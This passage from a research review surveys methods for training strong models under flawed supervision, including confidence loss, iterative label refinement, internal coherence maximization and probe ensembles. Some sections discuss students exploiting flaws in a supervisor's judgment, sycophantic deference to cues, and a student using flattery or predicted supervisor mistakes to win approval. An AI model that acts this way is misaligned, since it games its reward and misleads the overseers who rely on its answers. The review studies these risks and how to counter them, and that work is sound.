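If the loss made no difference, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only about 1% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence. The improvements were probably small, or some of the declines large. EleutherAI also estimates that models of this size fall in a range where OpenAI's plots show little benefit, so the replication doesn't contradict the 80% figure, but it suggests that the figure depends on a very large student.

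EleutherAI tried several other changes, mostly without success:

- It used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice. Performance didn't consistently improve.
- It skipped the examples on which the student was already confident. This was not convincingly better than plain training.
- It fitted simple classifiers to the student's activations and dropped the 10% of labels they disagreed with most. This did worse than plain training overall.

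One explanation is that plain training already elicits nearly all of these students' knowledge of the tasks. The relabelling experiment is also inherently limited, because after many repetitions the student should settle on whatever pattern it learns most readily, whether or not that pattern is correct.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the confidence loss on GPT-2 models, with data about harmless behaviour. The gain was again slight, though the weight on the student's own answers was only 0.2, compared with OpenAI's 0.5 to 0.75. Reverse cross-entropy helped more consistently. Ordinary cross-entropy treats the supervisor's probabilities as the target for the student's, and the reverse version swaps their roles. Students consistently did better with the reverse version than with the ordinary one.

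All these replications used supervisors with natural errors. None tested the most important assumption here, that the student starts out confident in the truth and not in the supervisor's mistake. If the mistake is a popular misconception that the student has absorbed from its training text, the loss will preserve it. Researchers with an answer key could check the assumption beforehand by measuring the student's confidence on the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

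### Correcting the data instead of the model

A chatbot usually learns from demonstrations, which are example answers that people have written, before it learns from people's comparisons of its own answers. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested what happens when both are unreliable.

The supervisors were mostly small language models. One copy of a small model learned from correct answers and then wrote demonstrations for new questions. Another copy learned to pick the better of two answers. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, database queries and safe instruction-following. The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters and the students 7 or 70 billion.

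Students trained on the faulty demonstrations beat their supervisors but stayed well below the strong ceiling. To close the rest of the gap, Ye and colleagues then trained them on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. This brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the students worse.

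The reason seems to be a tradeoff in choosing β, the DPO setting that holds the student close to where it started. With a low β, the student learned to exploit the flaws in the supervisor's judgment. A high β prevented this, but also prevented the large changes needed to undo the mistakes from the first stage. With perfect comparisons instead of the supervisor's, a low β worked best and DPO improved the student.

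Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
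5. Train a fresh student on the updated data, and repeat.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in answers it has trained on. Starting afresh each round lets a student change a lot without carrying over its predecessor's errors. The supervisor's comparisons also matter, since performance fell on every task when the researchers accepted new answers without asking the supervisor.

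The table gives accuracy on word problems, with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student. IPO, cDPO and rDPO are versions of DPO meant to work better with noisy preferences.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
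| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

After four rounds, label refinement was nearly 4 points ahead of DPO. It also did better in the other three settings, and its lead on word problems was larger with the 70-billion-parameter student.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the noise-resistant versions failed because they are designed for random flips, whereas a small model's errors are systematic. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the demonstrations were also faulty. A second run with the same number of random flips in the comparisons would help separate the two causes.

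Another test of label refinement used human supervisors. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to make each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described it as a natural forest missing from maps. When offered the model's correct explanation, a worker chose it as the replacement. Over two rounds, label refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter student more than DPO did.

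This is encouraging evidence about real human errors, though these may not be the most worrying kind. The results looked most like the simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons, so the workers apparently judged answers fairly well even in a hurry. People can recognise a good explanation of a random forest without already knowing what one is, but they may fail to if they hold a false belief about the subject.

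Ye and colleagues expect the data to improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. A supervisor can meet that condition overall but fail it on one topic. Suppose people compare 400 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong. On 300 pairs, they choose correctly 90% of the time. The other 100 pairs are about colds, and on those they always choose the wrong answer, which recommends antibiotics. They are right on 270 of the 400 pairs, or 67.5%, so the data should improve overall. But every change to the answers about colds replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

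### Finding the labels that are wrong

Other methods keep the usual training but try to identify labels that deserve less weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of DPO that leaves a comparison alone if the model's preference matches the label and adjusts it otherwise. With 10–30% of the labels flipped, judges preferred the resulting model to one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. Most of the labels the method adjusted had been flipped.

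This result is stronger than the one Ye and colleagues got with noise-resistant losses, but it was on an easier kind of error. Like the confidence loss, the method relies mainly on the assumption that when the model disagrees with a label, that is a sign the label is wrong. It therefore misses any mistake that the model shares or has already learned.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for an unwanted pattern in the gradients, the adjustments that each training example makes to the model. It assumes that the pattern pushes the model in one consistent direction, that the intended task is more complicated than that, and that the pretrained model gives the pattern low probability. Low-probability patterns produce larger adjustments, so they are easier to find.

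An invented error rule could satisfy all three assumptions. For instance, if a supervisor is wrong whenever a question mentions a river, the student won't have seen that pattern of errors in ordinary text. A common misconception is less likely to stand out, because the student has seen people express it many times. An experiment with an artificial rule could therefore make this method look better than it would be with human supervisors.

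When a model has several supervisors, researchers can also compare them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates for each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true preference. The algorithm estimates the true preferences from everyone's answers, uses them to estimate how reliable each person is, and then updates the preferences to reflect that reliability. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

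The algorithm can identify a careless annotator among careful ones. But if most of the annotators share a misconception, it may treat their answer as correct and give lower scores to the few who are right.

The difficulty extends beyond this algorithm. Li and Cai prove that, for a broad class of linear students, disagreements between supervisors contain no information about the error they share. Suppose three supervisors estimate a quantity as 12, 13 and 14. If the truth is 13, their errors are −1, 0 and 1. If the truth is 10, their errors are 2, 3 and 4. The supervisors disagree by the same amounts in both cases.

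A shared error can change which supervisor the student should learn from more. Li and Cai describe two worlds that differ only in the correct answers. The best student comes from weighting the two supervisors 5/8 and 3/8 in one world, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

Their remedy is a set of labels known to be correct. When the aim is only to weight the supervisors well, the number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how much is already settled by known facts about their training, not on how complicated the student is. This makes the remedy more practical, but it still requires some correct labels on questions that the shared error affects. *Trust Functions*, which also treats the problem as deciding which weak labels to believe, warns that confidently wrong labels are especially damaging when the student faces data unlike those the supervisor knows well.

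### Training without human labels

If people's labels are wrong in predictable ways, one option is not to use them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a pretrained model label a dataset itself and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for the set of labels that best fit together, according to the score

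U = α × P − I

P measures mutual predictability. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label in the dataset when shown all the other labels. I is the number of logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The weight α sets the balance between P and I.

Suppose there are four labels. If the model gives each one a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, P is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the model recognises no pattern in the labels and gives each one 0.5, P falls to −2.77. Calling every answer true would also make the labels very predictable, so the score needs a penalty for contradictions.

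Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also occasionally keeps changes that lower the score, but less often as the search continues. Starting with eight wrong labels instead of random ones reduced performance only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

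The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with the same models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to word problems | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | Crowdworkers' | 65.5% | 68.0% |
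| Guessing an author's gender | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People are poor at the last task, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators scored only 60% on a sample of 100 test questions, compared with about 80% for ICM. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

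In a control experiment on error structure, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels. They then put each set into the model's prompt as examples. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results, even though random flips had been among the least harmful errors in OpenAI's comparison. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's mistakes do less harm because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. The model would tend to make these mistakes anyway, so it learns little that is new from them.

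ICM can't find a goal when nothing points the model to it. Wen and colleagues made up a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A few labels from that person would presumably have revealed the preference, so training without human labels removes information about what people want as well as their errors.

### How much of the gain came from ICM?

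*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a January 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that much simpler methods came close to ICM on the same tasks. In one method, bootstrapping, the model labels some questions, sees its own answers as examples in the next prompt, and labels the questions again. On the helpfulness task, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example came within a point of prompts with correct labels. The example seems to have shown the model the format of the task, since its label gave no reliable information about the answer.

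They also found that, with a slightly different prompt, the untrained model reached about 75% on the gender task, ten points more than Wen and colleagues had measured. Most of the advantage over the human annotators, 80% against 60%, was therefore present before any training. On the misconceptions task, the rules about contradictions may have revealed some of the answers. They specified which responses to a question had to share a label, so one obviously false response could determine the labels of the rest.

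Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the official code with the original settings, label accuracy on the helpfulness task rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak isn't a fair solution, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

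With more than ten times as many examples, training on correct labels improved by about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly didn't improve and some collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale. They see no strong reason to expect such methods to bring out superhuman knowledge, and say the methods might fail, for example, where human misconceptions are consistent and prominent.

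### When something else stands out more than the truth

The same group then tested that worry directly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models pairs of solutions to word problems, one right and one wrong, and attached a distracting cue to one of the two at random. The cue was one of these:

- **Sycophancy:** the user mentions that a professor gave the same answer as that solution.
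- **Punctuation:** the solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense:** the solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

Because the cue is random, a model that always sided with the professor would be right half the time. The setup resembles OpenAI's experiment that put the supervisor's label in the prompt, except that here nobody rewards the model for following the cue.

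The researchers tested prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and several kinds of probe on a model's activations. Some probes needed no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its opposite confident, contrary scores. The researchers trained another kind of probe on labelled easy questions about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would also work on harder ones.

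Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation cue, and within 2 with the tense cue. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it stands out most to the model. If so, researchers will learn little about a weak supervisor that defers to authority by studying one that makes errors about punctuation.

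The same problem appeared in data where the distraction occurs naturally. One dataset contains political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, the answers from every method mostly matched political leaning. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method still matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a set of online comments, when the prompt was about sexual content, the answers from most methods matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual content.

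The team combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that one of them might pick up the truth even if the most prominent one didn't. They weighted the probes either by their agreement with one another or by their success on easy labelled questions. On the political statements, ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations were the only methods that followed accuracy more than leaning. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, notes that the same ensembles did not avoid the competing feature in the online comments.

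In one of two further tests on the mix of questions, methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on almost only safe ones. When at least 99% of the examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe trained on easy number comparisons never used the unbalanced data, which let it reach 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67.

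In the other, the researchers mixed word problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the word problems and unsure about the opinions. All the methods without full labels were about equally confident on both, and bootstrapping ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct. Without an answer key, users might not notice such a failure until it had done harm.

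Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in place of ICM, which was too expensive. They didn't test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so the confidence loss hasn't been tested on these cues, although they point out that it relies on similar ideas.

### Can a stronger model clean up the labels?

A student can also refine the weak labels before training on them, either by correcting each one or by answering each question again after seeing some of the supervisor's answers as examples. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of refinement can't fully remove a supervisor's bias. In the method of Ye and colleagues, by contrast, the supervisor makes the final decision on each change.

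Their argument depends on three main assumptions:

- A language model is a mixture of ways of answering, which they call concepts. A concept could be a persona, such as a careful doctor or a believer in folk remedies.
- Aligning the strong model only changes how often it uses each concept. It already has the right one.
- The supervisor's labels have a bias that the strong model doesn't know about.

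When the supervisor's errors are systematic, plain training on weak labels pulls the student towards a biased target, and more data doesn't help. Refinement does better, because the student uses the labels only to infer which concept people want and then answers in its own way. But it sometimes infers the wrong concept. If the supervisor always means the careful doctor persona and the student recognises this 90% of the time, one rewritten answer in ten will come from another persona. Rewriting more answers in the same way won't change that proportion.

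Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure that does remove the bias. It separately divides the strong model's answers and the supervisor's answers into concepts, then matches each of the supervisor's concepts to the most similar one in the strong model. The final model takes the proportions of the concepts from the supervisor and the answers from the strong model.

This works only if the supervisor's version of a concept is closer to the strong model's version of it than to any of the strong model's other concepts. A doctor with one mistaken belief about antibiotics would probably still match the careful doctor, and the mistake would disappear, but a doctor with many such beliefs might match the believer in folk remedies. The procedure also requires the concepts to be mathematically distinguishable, and the researchers concede that it may not be practical for real tasks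 such as mathematical reasoning.

A small experiment tested a simplified version by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the answers of four much weaker models. Training on the weak answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. The matching procedure, which grouped the strong model's answers into clusters and trained on the cluster most like the weak labels, preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. Teaching a style is much easier than correcting a false belief, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it supports applying it.

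### Modelling human error and subtracting it

The third assumption, that the strong model doesn't know its supervisor's bias, may not hold for future models. Knowing how people go wrong makes their errors easier to copy, but according to a proposal in an online forum discussion, a strong model that understands a mistake could recognise it as one and leave it out.

The proposal compares this to scientific research. The student considers several explanations for the supervisor's labels. Where the explanations conflict, it devises new questions that would distinguish between them and are easy enough for the supervisor to answer reliably. It then updates its beliefs based on the answers.

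Suppose a supervisor keeps approving antibiotics for colds. The supervisor may want patients to recover and be mistaken about the treatment, or may want people to take antibiotics whether or not they work. The student could ask whether doctors should prescribe a drug that has no effect on an illness. If the supervisor says no, the first explanation becomes much more likely, and the student can discount the supervisor's labels about colds.

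In the proposal's example, a student might predict that the supervisor will prefer an answer because it contains subtle flattery. Under the proposal, the student would use further questions, a debate or its knowledge of people's values to recognize that flattery causes mistakes, and would stop using it even though it earns approval.

Unlike filtering and the confidence loss, this method doesn't require errors to be rare, random or hard to learn, and a predictable error might even be easier to subtract. Evaluation-conditioned training has a similar aim but requires developers to describe the errors themselves.

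No experiment seems to have tested the whole proposal, and it has at least two serious difficulties. Labels alone can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference, since both lead to the same answers. The follow-up questions help only if the supervisor answers them without the same error. A supervisor who believes antibiotics kill every kind of germ will give consistent answers, and the student will have to rely on its own medical knowledge to notice the mistake.

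The other difficulty is that a student able to predict its supervisor's mistakes could use those predictions to win approval. Training has to reward the student for correcting for those mistakes, but ordinary approval rewards it for repeating them. Correct labels on a small set of questions that people are known to get wrong could provide the right reward, although the student might learn to be honest only on similar questions.

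### What each method assumes about errors

Debate depends on a judge who can recognise a sound objection, and evaluation-conditioned training on an accurate description of the evaluator's flaws. The other methods depend on these assumptions:

| Method | Errors in the tests | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence loss | Small models' own errors and a few injected patterns | The student is confident in the truth before it learns the supervisor's mistakes |
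| Iterative label refinement | Small models' errors and those of hurried people | The supervisor can recognise a better answer on the topics where its own answers are wrong |
| Reweighting disputed preferences | Flipped labels | The model disagrees with wrong labels more often than with right ones |
| Estimating each annotator's reliability | Inconsistent human feedback | Most annotators don't share the same mistake |
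| Internal coherence maximization | None from a supervisor, since it uses no outside labels | The truth is the pattern that stands out most to the model |
| Rewriting labels with the strong model | Answers from weaker models | The strong model can infer what people want from biased labels |
| Modelling and subtracting errors | None yet | The student can tell a mistake from a preference and has a reason to correct it |
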